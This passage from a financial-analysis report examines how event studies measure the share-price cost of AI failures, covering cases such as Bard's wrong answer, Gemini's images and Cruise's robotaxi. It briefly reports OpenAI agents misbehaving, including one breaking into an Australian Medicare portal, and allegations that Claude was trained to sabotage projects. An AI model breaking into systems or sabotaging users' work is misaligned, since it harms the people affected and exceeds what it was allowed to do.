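*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) treats estimates for single firms as case studies and recommends averaging over many events so that each firm's noise cancels out. This advice suits product recalls, which are frequent. But an analyst studying listed AI developers may have only one or two failures to work with, and can do little more than report the interval along with the estimate.

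### Leaks, other news and turbulent days

News of a failure may reach some investors early, for instance through an employee's post or a journalist's questions to the company. Starting the event window a few days sooner captures their selling but adds noise, since σ√d grows with each extra day. It may also lead an analyst to mistake an unrelated price move for the effect of a leak. For example, shares about to join the S&P 500 tend to rise before the announcement, and people have often attributed this to investors who anticipated it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that the rise disappeared once they allowed for influences on those shares that the usual models omit. AI shares also move together for reasons a simple market model misses, so a fall in the week before a failure becomes public may only reflect a general fall in AI shares.

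Unrelated news on the same day is harder to deal with. A researcher with hundreds of events can drop the affected ones, but someone studying a single failure cannot. Minute-by-minute prices help separate the effects of the failure and the other news if the two stories broke at different times. If they broke at the same time, as with the two stories that affected Nvidia on 4 December, the abnormal return measures only their combined effect.

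Large market movements magnify any error in beta. If the true beta in the example were 1.8 instead of 1.5, the estimate would be off by 0.3 percentage points on a day when the market fell 1%, but by 1.8 points, or $9 billion, on a day when it fell 6%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu showed how this can distort a result by re-examining a study by Acemoglu and colleagues of the leak, in November 2008, that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. Financial firms with connections to Geithner appeared to gain about 2% to 3% more than other financial firms over the next eleven trading days. But the market rose more than 6% on each of the first two days, and the connected firms had an average beta of 1.43, against 0.83 for the others, so they would have risen more even without the news.

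To correct for this, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu used synthetic control, which builds a portfolio of unaffected shares whose past returns match those of the affected ones as closely as possible. The portfolio's return after the event is an estimate of what the affected shares would have returned without it. When the portfolio could include any listed US company, the apparent gains shrank to between −0.3% and 0.4%, none of them significant. The method is attractive for AI companies because a broad market index tracks their shares poorly. But the best matches for an AI company are other AI companies, which a serious failure may also affect.

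Analysts can still use the ordinary market model despite these problems. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that it gives much the same answers as more elaborate methods when events fall on unrelated dates and the window is a day or two. Long windows are riskier because small errors accumulate. By their arithmetic, a beta that is wrong by 0.1 produces a false effect of 1.8% over three years if the market earns 6% a year more than safe assets. A claim that a failure depressed the share price for years therefore needs much stronger evidence than a claim about its effect on a single day.

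### Companies with little or no share history

Anthropic's eleven days of trading give at most ten close-to-close returns. The standard error of an estimated beta is roughly σ divided by the product of the market's standard deviation and the square root of the number of days. With 250 days, a σ of 2% and a market that typically moves 1% a day, the standard error is about 0.13. With ten days and a σ of 5%, which is plausible for a newly listed share, it is about 1.6, so a company whose true beta was 1.5 could easily appear to have a beta of zero or three.

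The usual workaround is to skip the regression and assume an alpha of zero and a beta of one, so that the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. MacKinlay recommends this only when necessary, because the assumption may be wrong. A beta of one is probably too low for an AI developer, whose shares are likely to swing more than the market. A better approach is to take a range of betas from listed companies with similar businesses and show the result for each. The choice of beta makes little difference if the market barely moved that day.

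The borrowed betas don't reduce the noise in Anthropic's daily returns. Its shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, and an abnormal return of −4.5% would be hard to distinguish from swings of that size.

Failures at private developers are harder still to measure. An analyst can measure the return on a listed investor's shares, but must then scale it up to estimate the developer's loss. If an investor worth $3 trillion holds a $150 billion stake in a private AI developer, a failure that destroys 20% of the developer's value would cost the investor $30 billion, or 1% of its own value. If the investor's shares have a σ of 1.5%, the t-statistic is −0.67, so the loss can't be distinguished from normal variation in the share price. Scaling up also multiplies every error by twenty, because the stake is one-twentieth of the investor's value. A margin of 3 percentage points either way on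 the investor's return becomes about 60 points on the developer's.

A holding company with 40% of its value in the same developer would be a far better gauge, because its shares should fall by 8%. So if OpenAI makes up more of SoftBank's value than of Microsoft's, it is worth looking at SoftBank as well as Microsoft after a failure at OpenAI. But SoftBank's main listing is in Tokyo, so news that breaks during the American day affects its price there only on the next trading day. Such investors may also sell computing power to the developer or compete with it, and those interests will affect their share prices too.

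### An index that contains the damage

The market model assumes that the failure did not affect the market. In the example, the analyst subtracted 1.5 percentage points because the market had fallen 1%. If the failure caused that fall, the subtraction removed $7.5 billion of real damage, and the true loss was $30 billion.

This is a serious risk when a few AI companies make up much of the index. Let a be the failure's true effect on the company, w the company's weight in the index, c the effect on other affected companies and v their combined weight. The abnormal return the analyst measures, leaving aside ordinary noise, is

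a − β(wa + vc)

Suppose a failure lowers a company's share price by 6%. The company makes up 20% of an AI-sector index, its beta against that index is 1, and affected competitors make up another 60%. If the competitors' shares fall 3% on the news, the index falls 3% and the measured loss is 3%, half the true loss. If their shares rise 3% because investors expect them to win customers, the index rises 0.6% and the measured loss is 6.6%. A broad index reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. If the company makes up 5% of a broad index and the competitors 25%, the company's beta is 1.5, and the competitors' shares fall 3%, the measured loss is 4.4%.

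Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give examples of both errors. When Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its competitor AMD rose. An index containing AMD would therefore have been too high and made Intel's loss look too large. In June 2021, Biogen rose after US regulators approved its Alzheimer's drug, and so did Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar one. An index containing Eli Lilly would have made Biogen's gain look too small.

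Suggested remedies for an industry index that includes affected competitors are to remove those competitors, try other indices, use only a broad market index, estimate what the industry index would have returned without the failure, or look at price movements within the day. Removing competitors is the most direct remedy, but the analyst has to decide which companies were affected. After Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, the shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell, though none of them is an AI developer. The analyst should choose the companies based on what they do, before seeing how their shares moved, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to reach a convenient answer.

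### When one failure hits many companies

A failure that made governments consider halting AI training would move dozens of shares on the same day. It is tempting to treat each as separate evidence. If N shares really were independent, the standard error of their average abnormal return would be σ/√N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. But AI shares tend to move together even after subtracting the market's movement. If r is the average correlation between their residuals, the correct formula is

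standard error = (σ/√N) × √(1 + (N − 1)r)

Suppose 20 AI shares lose an average of 1% more than the model predicts, and each has a σ of 2%. If these abnormal returns are treated as independent, the t-statistic is −2.24. With a correlation (r) of 0.05 between them, it shrinks to −1.60, and with a correlation of 0.2, to −1.02. Adding more shares would barely help at a correlation of 0.2, because the standard error can never fall below σ√r, or about 0.9 percentage points. Kolari and Pynnonen (2010), in *Event Study Testing with Cross-Sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*, found that when events share a date, even fairly low correlation leads researchers to report effects far too often. A simple remedy is to combine the shares into a portfolio and treat its return as a single observation. Kolari and Pynnonen proposed a corrected test that detects real effects more often than the portfolio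 method.

Standard errors can also be too small because big news makes shares more volatile. If σ is estimated from quiet months, a large movement will look more unusual than it is, as in the last row of the earlier table. To allow for this, researchers divide each abnormal return by that share's usual σ and measure how widely these scaled returns vary across companies at the time of the event. This isn't possible with only one company, but an analyst can check how far its shares moved on other days with important news, such as earnings announcements.

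### Why the cost of cyberattacks is in dispute

Cyberattacks are a useful test of event studies because they are sudden and common, and often resemble a break-in by an AI agent. Researchers have used the method on cyberattacks for more than twenty years and still disagree about whether the average attack costs shareholders anything measurable.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, examined 776 incidents at US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. They adjusted for market movements, company size and share price relative to book value. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news (t = −2.16) and −0.30% over three days (t = −2.22). Over eleven days it was −0.39%, which was not statistically significant. They estimated the average loss on the day of the news at about $309 million per company.

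The $309 million figure is the average percentage loss multiplied by the companies' average market value, $206 billion. This calculation is right only if large and small companies lose the same percentage on average. If one company worth $400 billion lost nothing and another worth $12 billion lost 0.30%, their average value would be $206 billion and their average percentage loss 0.15%. Multiplying these also gives $309 million, but the true average loss would be $18 million. In the study, when widely read media reported an attack, the smaller half of companies lost 0.79% over three days, while the larger half lost only 0.06%, which was indistinguishable from zero. The $309 million is therefore probably much too high, even if the percentages are right.

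*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, gives a far larger figure of $277 billion, which is the total for 167 incidents at 73 North American companies from 2012 to 2022. That averages about $1.7 billion per incident, but the median was $123 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total. A 1% move in the share price of a company worth $2 trillion changes such a total by $20 billion, whether or not the attack caused the move.

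Maréchal and colleagues then tested their result more strictly. Over three days, the average abnormal return was −0.74%, with an ordinary t-statistic of −1.86. After they corrected for the extra volatility around the news and for correlation between companies, the t-statistic was −0.70. When they repeated the test with different benchmarks, estimation methods and subsets of the data, the ordinary t-statistics ranged from −1.86 to −2.58, but none was larger in magnitude than −1.23 after both corrections.

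The correction for correlation may be too severe, because it was designed for events that share a date. These incidents were spread over about a decade, and most of their three-day windows should not overlap. But the average correlation was only 0.012, so removing the correction would move the t-statistic from −0.70 to about −1.2 at most. The extra volatility has a larger effect on the result, and there is no good reason to ignore it.

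The corrected result is better supported. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali had a much larger sample, which should help detect a small loss, but they describe no correction for volatility around the news. Their t-statistic of −2.16 would fall below 1.96 in absolute value if the true standard error were just over 10% larger than their estimate. Both studies estimate a small average loss, and neither shows that attacks are harmless. But they do show that the average across all incidents is too small and too variable to measure reliably, so neither $309 million nor $277 billion should serve as a starting point for the cost of an AI failure.

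Some kinds of attack may cost shareholders more than others. Maréchal and colleagues estimated a loss of about 1.3% for data breaches, but in the full sample this was significant only at the 10% level. They tested eleven types of incident, so we would expect roughly one result that strong by chance. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the same finding from the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

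Since 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report cyber incidents that a reasonable investor would consider important. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, collected 54 of these reports from 36 companies and measured the change in the company's share price from the close before each report to the close five trading days after it. The average change was −3.07%, with a t-statistic of −2.41. This loss is several times that in the other two studies, which makes sense if companies report only their worst incidents.

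Block did not subtract the market's movement. That probably made little difference to the average, since the market typically gains about 0.3% over six trading days, but it added noise. A bigger concern is that investors may have heard about an attack before the company filed its report, in which case some of the loss came earlier. Block also treated all 54 reports as independent, although 15 of the companies filed more than one.

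Almost all of the loss was at small companies. Those worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49%, while larger ones rose by 0.43%. The gap may be partly artificial because Block sorted companies by their market value when collecting the data rather than before the incident, so a company could have ended up in the small group because its shares had collapsed in the meantime. Still, the pattern matches what Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found for widely reported attacks, so a percentage loss taken from small companies should not be applied to an AI developer worth a trillion dollars. Cyberattacks are also an imperfect comparison because the company attacked is usually the victim, whereas a developer whose model breaks into someone else's system has a defect in the product it sells.

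## What known AI failures did to share prices

Few researchers have run event studies on AI failures, and the largest loss they report is the hardest to believe. Individual cases provide some of the missing evidence, but many of the worst failures happened at companies with no listed shares.

### Studies that average several failures

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) studied five US firms that had suffered AI incidents. Their cumulative abnormal returns averaged -21.04% over a short period. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Firms with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker operating cash flow than firms without them.

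A 21% loss is about seven times the average that Block found for cyber incidents serious enough to report to the regulator. For a bank worth $200 billion, that is $42 billion, and it is hard to think of a chatbot or credit-scoring error that would cost a bank so much in fines and lost customers. With only five firms, one extreme result can produce an average this large. If four firms lost 5% and the fifth lost 85%, as a bank can when depositors panic, the average would be 21%, but the t-statistic would be only −1.3, short of the roughly −2.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. Given the bankruptcy finding, some of these firms may also have been in trouble already, with their shares falling for reasons unrelated to AI.

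The industry figure is no more reliable. If bank shares as a group typically move 1% a day for reasons unrelated to the overall market, an average over five separate three-day windows has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is six times the reported effect. Neither figure should be used to estimate what an AI failure would cost.

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and they fell more for small companies and after more recent failures. Failures of accuracy cost shareholders most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Research on cyberattacks found the same difference between small and large companies, which makes that result easier to trust.

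The ranking of the four types is less certain. If each type had 30 events and each share had a daily standard deviation of 2%, two types would have to differ by about 1.8 percentage points over three days for the difference to be statistically significant. Still, it makes sense for accuracy to rank first, because a customer who gets wrong answers may stop paying, whereas the people an unfair system harms are often not its customers.

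*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, found that three controversies had no consistent effect on share prices. In October 2018 the press reported that an Amazon recruiting tool had marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned women's organisations. In November 2019 customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had written about the dangers of language models. The two-day average abnormal returns were 0.12%, 0.7% and −1.46% respectively. Only the last was statistically significant, and it mostly reversed the next day.

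This null result is weak evidence that investors ignore biased AI, because each figure is an average over ten large technology companies. If Amazon alone had lost 3%, the average would have moved by only 0.3 percentage points. The date used for the Apple Card, 19 November, was more than a week after the complaints spread on Twitter. New York's financial regulator later found no evidence of discrimination, so the AI system may not have failed. Gebru's dismissal was not a system failure.

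Chinchankar tested the method on Bill Gates's departure from Microsoft's board, found that the ten companies gained 8.38% over two days, and took this as validation. One director's departure can't plausibly have caused a gain that large. Gates left in March 2020, when the pandemic was moving share prices by several per cent a day, and the model probably failed to remove those movements.

### Why incident databases are hard to use

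Public databases list many more AI incidents than these small samples include. The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers news reports automatically, listed about 18,489 incidents and hazards by October 2026.

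Many of these entries are not reliability failures. On one day in October, the OECD's monitor included a man arrested for using AI to cheat in Brazil's bar exam, a US senator's objection to AI-generated campaign calls, and a dispute over a proposed data centre in Nova Scotia. An event study that included such entries would mostly measure noise, and its average would move towards zero. The AI Incident Database is more selective, but contributors are told to submit an event when in doubt. One editor, Daniel Atherton, is credited with 902 new incidents, so the database's contents depend heavily on what one person noticed.

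*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents from three databases with companies' disclosures. It distinguished the company that provided each AI system from the one that used it, which would help an analyst choose the right share price. But the dataset dates an incident by when the harm began, if known, and otherwise by the date in the database. Investors may have found out on a different day, so an analyst would have to check the news coverage of every incident before using it.

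### Google's Bard error

On 8 February 2023, Reuters reported that an advertisement for Bard, Google's new chatbot, contained a wrong answer. Bard had suggested that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but an older telescope had done so in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 7.68%, from $107.64 to $99.37 (IOL, 2023, *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion*). The S&P 500 lost 1.1% that day and the Nasdaq 1.7%, as Federal Reserve officials warned of further interest-rate rises (Valetkevitch, 2023, *US stocks Wall St falls after recent strong gains Alphabet shares sink*).

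Assuming a beta of one, Alphabet's abnormal return was −6.6% against the S&P 500 and −6.0% against the Nasdaq. Using the S&P 500 figure, about $86 billion of the $100 billion loss in market value remains after allowing for the market. Because Alphabet was the biggest drag on both indices, subtracting their falls also removes a little of its own loss. Even with a daily standard deviation of 2%, the t-statistic would be about −3, so the fall was outside Alphabet's normal daily variation.

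It is much less clear that the wrong answer caused the fall. Microsoft had launched a version of Bing with ChatGPT functions the day before. On the day of the fall, Google gave a presentation that didn't explain how or when it would add Bard to its main search product. The Reuters report carried by TechCentral attributed the fall to both the error and the disappointing presentation, and quoted an analyst who thought Google had rushed its announcement to catch up. The error came to light just before the presentation, so their effects would be hard to separate even with minute-by-minute prices. The shares opened at $102.05, by which point about two-thirds of the day's fall had already happened.

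If investors thought Google was losing the search business to Microsoft, Microsoft's shares should have risen. They rose about 3% during the day but closed 0.31% lower, according to PhoneArena's *Google's Bard AI chatbot makes incredible $100 billion blunder*. They beat the S&P 500 by about 0.8 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from noise. This doesn't rule out the competitive explanation, because Microsoft's shares could have already risen on its own launch the day before.

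A better comparison came a week later, when an independent researcher, Dmitri Brereton, found several errors in Microsoft's demonstration of Bing. Bing had given the clothing company Gap an adjusted operating margin of 5.9%, when the true figure was 3.9%, and had forecast rising sales when Gap expected a decline. These mistakes were arguably worse than Bard's, because an investor could have acted on them. Yet *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) mentioned no fall in Microsoft's shares, and a fall as large as Alphabet's would have been worth reporting. Bing had only about 3% of the search market, as Mezha.Media pointed out, so Microsoft had little search revenue to lose. The errors also went unnoticed for a week, and by then the launch was no longer news.

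Alphabet's shares kept falling, and their total loss soon reached 18%, according to The Irish Times' *Rumours of Google's search engine demise have been greatly exaggerated* (2023). They then recovered. On 11 May, after Google announced at its developer conference that it would put generative AI into search, they closed at $116.57 (Red Herring's *Alphabet shares jump after AI focused developer conference*), 8% above their price before the Bard error. Within a week of the conference, the shares had caught up with those of companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which they had trailed that year (Wittenstein's *Alphabet defies its doubters and adds $115 billion in value*, 2023).

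The recovery is easier to explain if investors had feared competition rather than inaccuracy. In those three months Google had shown that it could put AI into its main product, but not that its chatbot had stopped making things up. By August there was still no sign that Bing had taken its customers. The figure of about 6% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what the wrong answer cost, and the true cost may have been much lower.

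### Gemini's images and GM's robotaxis

A year later, users of Gemini, Bard's successor, found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Second World War German soldiers who were Black or Asian. On Thursday 22 February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday, while the broad market barely moved.

The delay makes this fall harder to attribute to the AI failure than Bard's. Investors had known about the images and the suspension for two trading days. Over the weekend, commentators began to ask whether the episode revealed deeper problems with Google's management and its ability to compete in AI, and some investors may have sold for that reason. But an analyst who can choose any day in the week after a failure will often find one when the shares fell. In late April, strong results and a first dividend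 took the shares to a record, so any damage was either temporary or small enough for good profits to outweigh it.

General Motors (GM) had a more serious failure, but its share price is even less informative. On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. The same day, GM published quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, and the union extended the strike to one of GM's most profitable plants.

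Any movement in GM's shares that day combines all of this news. It also isn't obvious that investors should have marked GM down for the suspension. Cruise was losing large sums, and a shareholder who never expected it to make a profit might have welcomed a reason to spend less on it. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The accident destroyed much of Cruise's potential value, but GM's shareholders lost only the value they had expected from it.

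### Failures at companies without listed shares

The most serious early failure was in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was private until May 2019, so it had no public share price when the crash happened. Investors knew about the death by the time the shares began trading. Uber sold the self-driving unit in 2020.

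The best-known failures of xAI's Grok also came before its shares were publicly traded, so there was no share price to react. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Around the start of 2026 users got it to produce sexualised images of real people, which prompted regulators in several countries to get involved. The second case is partly misuse, since Grok did what those users asked, but its safeguards also failed. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed only in June 2026, at a value of $1.75 trillion (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*), so its first public shareholders could take both episodes into account. A later failure would have to be severe to noticeably affect SpaceX's share price. If xAI made up a fifth of the company's value, a failure that destroyed a tenth of xAI's value would lower the share price by only 2%.

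OpenAI had the most varied record of failures in 2026. It published accounts of a series of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and paused some training in August and again in September. In June, one of its agents broke into an Australian Medicare portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, so the event date is three months after the break-in.

Microsoft's and SoftBank's share prices can detectably reflect only very large losses at OpenAI. In the earlier example of an investor with a 5% stake, the developer would have to lose about 59% of its value in a day for the fall in the investor's shares to be statistically significant. With a 40% stake and a daily standard deviation of 3%, the threshold is about 15%. The effect of the September pause is also hard to isolate because AI shares fell that month after calls to slow development, so a drop in either company's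 shares could reflect those calls instead.

### Anthropic since its listing

Anthropic's own share price can be studied without a proxy, but an analyst could easily blame the wrong cause for a fall. In the first big fall after the opening days, on 24 November 2026, the shares dropped as low as $75.61 and closed 6.5% lower at $81.91 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). None of the explanations involved an AI failure. *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) said the cause was not immediately clear. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) called the drop "the real price discovery", meaning investors were still working out what the company was worth. If Anthropic had disclosed another break-in that morning, journalists would probably have blamed the break-in for the whole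 fall.

By 29 November several software developers had accused Anthropic of training Claude to sabotage certain projects. Anthropic denied this but admitted to mistakes, according to a German report, *Sabotiert Claude bestimmte Projekte?* (2026). The allegation concerned Anthropic's core product, yet the shares rose by more than 10% on Friday 27 November and by another 15.9% on Monday, closing at $106.45 (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026)). Investors may have dismissed the allegation or not heard of it. It may also have lowered the price by a few per cent, an effect the rally would have concealed.

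Other news further complicates that Monday. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. A pause ought to reduce a company's value slightly, because it delays revenue. At a required return of 9%, receiving all future cash a month late lowers the value by only 0.7%. Investors might gladly accept that loss if they thought the pause made a disaster less likely, or if it suggested that the unreleased model was unusually powerful.

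But the shares had already jumped in the previous session, and Monday's 15.9% gain was not statistically significant. The five daily returns before it had a standard deviation of about 8%, so the gain was roughly two standard deviations. With so few returns, it would have had to be about 2.8 standard deviations to be significant. The episode is weak evidence that investors reward caution, though it suggests that they did not regard this pause as a catastrophe.

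Alarming news about AI can also be good news for a developer. On 3 December Anthropic's shares reached a then-record $123.18 while investors were considering AI advances that could weaken the cryptography protecting computer systems (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). The models had done what researchers asked, so this was not a reliability failure. Counting all alarming AI news as failures would wrongly suggest that failures raise share prices.

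### How famous falls distort the record

People remember the Bard error because Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, but few remember the errors in Microsoft's demonstration. Anyone who lists AI failures from memory, or by searching for "shares fall after AI error", will therefore select partly for large falls and tend to overestimate how far shares typically fall.

Selective reporting can greatly exaggerate the average loss. Suppose 1,000 failures each cost a company 0.2% of its value on average, while its shares also move with a standard deviation of 2% a day for unrelated reasons. By chance, about eight of the companies' shares will fall by more than 5% on the day of the news. If journalists write only about those eight, the average reported loss will be 5.7%, about 28 times the true effect, even if every article gives the share price correctly.

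Incident databases reduce this bias but do not remove it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of research that relies on publicly reported incidents. A steep fall in a share price can itself attract the coverage that gets a failure recorded. The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because the private companies missing from it include Uber, xAI and OpenAI, whose failures were among the most serious. To build a fair sample, an analyst would fix the definition of a failure and list the date on which the public first learned of each one before looking at prices. The analyst would then report every case, including those in which the shares rose.

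### What made some failures more costly

The cases can be compared on three features that should affect a company's value: whether the failure involved its core product, whether it exposed a weakness relative to a competitor, and whether it brought in a regulator.

| Failure | Core product | Weakness against a competitor | Regulator | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's wrong answer | Search, indirectly | Yes | No | Alphabet fell 6.0% to 6.6% more than the market |
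| Bing's wrong figures | No | No | No | No fall reported |
| Gemini's images | Partly | Yes | No | Alphabet fell more than 4%, two trading days after the suspension |
| Cruise's accident | No | Yes | Yes | Effect on GM inseparable from the strike and results |
| Apple Card complaints | No | No | Yes | No significant fall across ten technology firms |
| Claude sabotage allegations | Yes | Unclear | No | Anthropic rose |

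The two clearest falls were both in Alphabet's shares, at times when investors already doubted that the company could keep up in AI. The shares seem to have fallen further because a visible mistake supported an existing worry about its most profitable business. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it rests on six cases. Since both falls involve the same company, they may reflect Alphabet's circumstances as much as the effect of AI failures.

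Past failures provide the least evidence about the effect of regulators, who may matter most to a frontier developer. GM still had its truck business when California suspended Cruise's permits, and the Apple Card was a minor product for Apple. Anthropic has no comparable second business, so if a regulator suspended Claude after a failure, the company would lose most of its revenue.

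## Separating lost reputation from fines and repairs

An event study estimates the total that a failure cost shareholders. Part of that total is what the company will have to pay in fines, compensation and repairs. Most of the rest is business that investors expect it to lose because people trust it less. Lawyers and engineers can estimate the payments, but the company is never billed for lost trust, so economists infer that loss from share prices.

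### Reputation as an asset

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained why customers pay more to a seller they trust. They imagined a market with no courts to enforce promises, in which buyers can't judge a product's quality until they buy it. A seller can promise high quality, deliver something cheaper to make and keep the difference. Buyers can respond only by taking their business elsewhere.

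Suppose it costs $80 a year to serve a customer properly and $50 to do it badly. If competition drives the price down to $80, an honest seller only covers its costs. It would lose nothing if the customer left, and cheating once would save it $30, so it will cheat. At a price of $90, the honest seller earns an extra $10 a year for as long as the customer stays. Discounted at 9%, those future payments are worth $10/0.09, or $111, far more than the $30 it would gain by cheating. The lowest premium over the $80 cost that keeps the seller honest is $2.70 a year, since $2.70/0.09 = $30.

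Klein and Leffler assumed that every buyer hears about the cheating by the next purchase and never forgets it. Even so, the seller in their model cheats unless the price is far enough above its costs. If news spreads slowly or new buyers keep arriving, cheating is more profitable and this premium has to be higher.

The $111 is the value of the seller's reputation with one customer. With a million customers, the reputation is worth $111 million, and the share price includes that value even if the company's accounts do not. A failure destroys this value to the extent that customers decide they can no longer rely on the seller.

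An AI developer's customers are much like Klein and Leffler's buyers, because a model that passes a thousand tests may still fail at the next task. But the theory is about deliberate cheating, and most reliability failures are accidents. An accident should damage a reputation only if customers take it as a sign that the product is worse than they thought or that the developer skimped on testing. A developer that sells close to cost to win customers has little premium to lose today, but its shareholders would lose the profits they expect later.

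### The residual method

Economists usually measure lost reputation by subtraction:

reputational loss = abnormal loss − expected fines − expected compensation − expected repair costs

The invented AI company from the event-study example lost $22.5 billion in market value. If investors expect $3 billion in fines and $4.5 billion in repairs and compensation, the remaining $15 billion is the reputational loss. That is five times the fines but only twice the total direct costs, so the claim that "reputation costs five times as much" is true only in comparison with the fines.

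Any error in the cost estimates produces an error of the same size in the residual. The next table keeps the total loss at $22.5 billion and changes one estimate at a time.

| Expected costs | Direct costs | Reputational loss | Multiple of fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | $7.5 billion | $15.0 billion | 5.0 |
| Fines of $1 billion | $5.5 billion | $17.0 billion | 17.0 |
| Fines of $6 billion | $10.5 billion | $12.0 billion | 2.0 |
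| Repairs and compensation of $9 billion | $12.0 billion | $10.5 billion | 3.5 |

The dollar figure changes moderately, but the multiple ranges from 2 to 17. A lenient regulator can make the multiple very large even if customers react no more strongly to the failure, so multiples from different countries or periods are hard to compare.

The residual also contains all the noise in the share price. Subtracting $7.5 billion reduces the estimated loss but leaves its standard error at $10 billion, so the t-statistic goes from −2.25, which is statistically significant, to −1.5, which is not. The 95% confidence interval for the residual runs from a gain of about $5 billion to a loss of about $35 billion. An analyst could reasonably conclude that the failure hurt this company's shareholders without being able to show that it hurt the company's reputation.

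The formula uses the costs investors expected on the day, but researchers usually know only what the company eventually paid. The two may be close on average across hundreds of companies without being close for any one of them. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of why some polluters paid much more than others. If researchers studying many past cases could not predict the penalties, investors probably could not predict the penalty on the first day of a new case.

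"Reputational loss" is too narrow a name for what remains after subtracting fines and repairs. The remainder also includes higher borrowing costs, managers' time, the cost of new controls, and the cost of later failures that investors now expect. If a regulator stopped a frontier developer from selling a model for a year, the cost of the delay would be in the remainder even if no customer had lost trust. An analyst who expects such a halt should estimate its cost separately.

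### Fraud and false accounts

The largest reputational losses in this research follow fraud. In a 1993 study, Karpoff and Lott examined companies accused of defrauding private parties, such as customers and suppliers. According to the University of Washington, the companies lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, and fines, restitution and other legal costs explained only 5.5% of the loss. That leaves about $57 million per company to be explained by lost sales and higher costs.

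In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value, added up over every announcement in the case. Most of the loss came early, as share prices fell by an average of 25% on the news that triggered the investigation and another 9.6% on the first announcement of official action.

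When a company has falsified its accounts, part of the fall in its share price corrects the earlier inflation. Suppose a company worth $150 exaggerates its assets and its market value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, its value should fall by $15 even if everyone trusts the company as much as before. Karpoff and colleagues call this the readjustment effect and subtract it too. They estimated it by multiplying each company's largest write-off during the case by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

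For the 384 companies with enough data, the losses came to $152.5 billion. Fines and settlements accounted for $13.6 billion and the readjustment effect for $37.4 billion. The remaining $101.5 billion, two-thirds of the total, was reputational loss, about seven and a half times the fines and settlements. The readjustment effect is the least certain of these figures, but it would have to be almost four times as large to reduce the reputational loss to zero. The reputational loss therefore seems to have been large, though its exact ratio to the fines and settlements is uncertain.

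These figures still shouldn't be applied to an AI company whose model makes mistakes. Companies that falsify their accounts have deceived their lenders and shareholders, and 190 of the 384 failed or left the stock exchange during the case. A closer parallel would be a developer that knowingly misreported its safety tests. However, Karpoff and colleagues found that reputation made up a larger share of the loss at companies with research spending or large intangible assets, and every AI developer fits that description. The evidence for this is modest, because both results were significant only at the 10% level.

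An AI failure can produce a similar readjustment effect, which is easy to mistake for lost reputation. If investors believe that an agent completes 95% of its tasks unaided, and a failure reveals that the true figure is 80%, part of the fall in the share price corrects their earlier belief. This may account for some of Alphabet's fall after the Bard error, since investors were learning how far behind Google was. In cases of false accounts, researchers could use write-offs to measure the correction. Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for an AI model, so the loss that remains after subtracting fines and repairs will usually include both the correction and lost trust.

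### Harm to outsiders

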